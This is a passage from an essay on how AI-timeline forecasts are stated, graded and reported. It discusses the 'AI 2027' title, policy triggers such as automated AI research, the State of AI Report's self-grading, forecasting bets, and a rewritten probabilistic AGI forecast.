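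Kokotajlo replied that the team had asked Yudkowsky for advice early on and would probably have changed the title if he had objected before publication. Kokotajlo had originally preferred "What 2027 Looks Like". He now thinks only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than the one used.

Another defence of the title is that the year won't matter. If AI has transformed the world by the end of 2027, nobody will complain, and if it still looks like an ordinary technology, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have protected it from criticism. The second claim is doubtful, because a later year would have been closer to the authors' medians and would not have passed so soon. Because of the title, they have also had to explain repeatedly that they were never confident of 2027.

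The drawback of Yudkowsky's alternative is that people will still infer a date from what a prominent forecaster says and does, and the forecaster can always reply that he never gave one. Yudkowsky's critics pointed out that he had implied dates himself, including in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that the world would end by 2030. A scenario without a year in its title, published with the authors' probabilities at the top, would have kept most of the benefits of *AI 2027* with less risk.

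### Plans that don't need one date

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to ask how to prepare for several possible futures rather than when AGI will arrive. They recommend that officials use forecasts to structure scenarios, as defence planners do for possible attacks, rather than plan around a single estimate.

This makes the exact date less important, but governments still need probabilities because they can't afford to prepare for every disaster they can imagine. As with salting roads, whether to act depends on how likely the harm is and how much prevention costs, though the costs are much less certain for AI.

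Milestones without dates are more useful in policy planning than in a headline, because officials can decide in advance which events should make them reconsider their plans. The triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest include AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own and AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. They would match each policy to the relevant evidence, tying security measures to AI's capabilities and help for workers to changes in employment. They also think annual reviews would be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s.

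AI research may be approaching the 50% trigger. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an internal Anthropic index in which the company's model Claude led 26% of measured research and development work on models in August, up from under 1% in February. Forecasters need to define a trigger as carefully as a date, because people still set the tasks and supervised the work, and it isn't clear that leading a task in this sense means substantially automating it. The index also covers only one company.

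Mowshowitz proposes that a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time than 2027, or if it fails when the crucial events don't happen in 2027. A student who leaves university because they expect AGI next year has no fallback if it comes later. A ministry that schedules its first AI emergency exercise for 2029 is also planning badly, because it has no plan for AGI arriving before then. To apply this test, people need to know the chances of an early and a late arrival, which a median alone doesn't provide.

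### What makes a forecast gradable

Benaich's undefined "AGI 2027" is odd because he usually takes grading seriously in his annual review. The State of AI Report (2026) says every prediction should have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The next edition grades each one as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a reason.

"AGI 2027" doesn't define AGI or set a threshold for it. Even the deadline is unclear. The predictions cover the following 12 months and the review usually comes out in October, so the next edition may have to grade this one before 2027 ends. In 2025 the review predicted that opposition to data centres would sway some of the November 2026 elections, and in October 2026, before the vote, it could only grade that prediction as partial.

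The review's 2026 edition graded the previous year's ten predictions as two hits, five partials and three misses. Since 2018 the review has graded 69 predictions and counted 33 (48%) as hits. Many of the misses were errors of timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but it took longer.

Benaich's team grades its own predictions, sometimes generously. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists all the verdicts. One prediction from 2023 was that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the American singles chart or Spotify's list of the year's top hits. The team marked it correct because "Heart on My Sleeve" had already done this, though that song came out before the prediction, and because another song had reached a chart in Germany, though only at number 27. The team also says it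 never edits a prediction's wording, but according to its own scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened one from the previous year to "acquires or builds".

Outsiders can find these problems only because the team publishes its reasons, which few forecasters do. The team says that most of its predictions concern unlikely events, so it shouldn't have to get more than half of them right. That may be fair, but without a probability for each prediction, nobody can tell whether 48% is a good score.

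The 2027 list also includes a much better prediction about the approach of AGI, which is that an autonomous AI team setting its own agenda will beat human-led research on models when both have equal time and computing power. Someone would still have to define winning, but people who disagreed about the result would at least be judging the same comparison.

### Keeping a record

The AI Futures Project now presents its forecasts more carefully than it did in April 2025. Besides adding the foreword note and new default settings, it publishes updates every few months, whether its dates have moved earlier or later. Its log of past medians gives a source or a reason for most entries and marks those that have neither. For example, in mid-2024 Lifland moved his date three years earlier, and he has since forgotten why.

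The group also distinguishes its model's forecasts from its members' own, which can differ in either direction. In January 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for top-expert-dominating AI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out some ways AI could speed up its own progress.

The next step is to publish scores, though poor ones reflect badly on the forecaster. Lifland and Kokotajlo published scores for *AI 2027*, and Todd published his own underestimates alongside other forecasters'.

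Bets also create a record, with a deadline and a judge. Soon after *AI 2027* came out, the researcher Jan Kulveit bet the AI Futures Project that it would prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*. He will pay $800 in April 2028 if he is wrong and receive $100 if he is right. To expect a profit, he must think his chance of winning is above 89%, so the bet shows he was very confident. It shows much less about the group's confidence, because the group needs only an 11% chance of winning to expect a profit. In its announcement, the group joked that it was giving money away to Kulveit.

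A few bets can't replace a record of scored forecasts. The stakes here are small, and the group complained that most of the bets sceptics offered depended on whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028. Winning ten bets on that same question would provide little more evidence of a forecaster's skill than winning one.

### One headline and one forecast, rewritten

In January 2026 *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". An accurate headline of the same length could have been "AI forecaster's even-odds date for AGI slips from 2028 to 2030". This version compares one median with another and names an event for which Kokotajlo had given a date.

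The invented forecaster could replace "AGI in 2027" with this:

> I give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 63% chance by the end of 2030. I give a 15% chance that it comes after 2040 or never. By AGI I mean a system on sale that can do any remote office job as well as a typical employee. These figures allow for the possibility that governments slow AI down. I would move my dates earlier if AI began to finish month-long software projects without help, and later if the tasks it can complete stopped getting longer for a year.

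A reporter with room for only the first sentence would still have the event, two dates and the probability of each.
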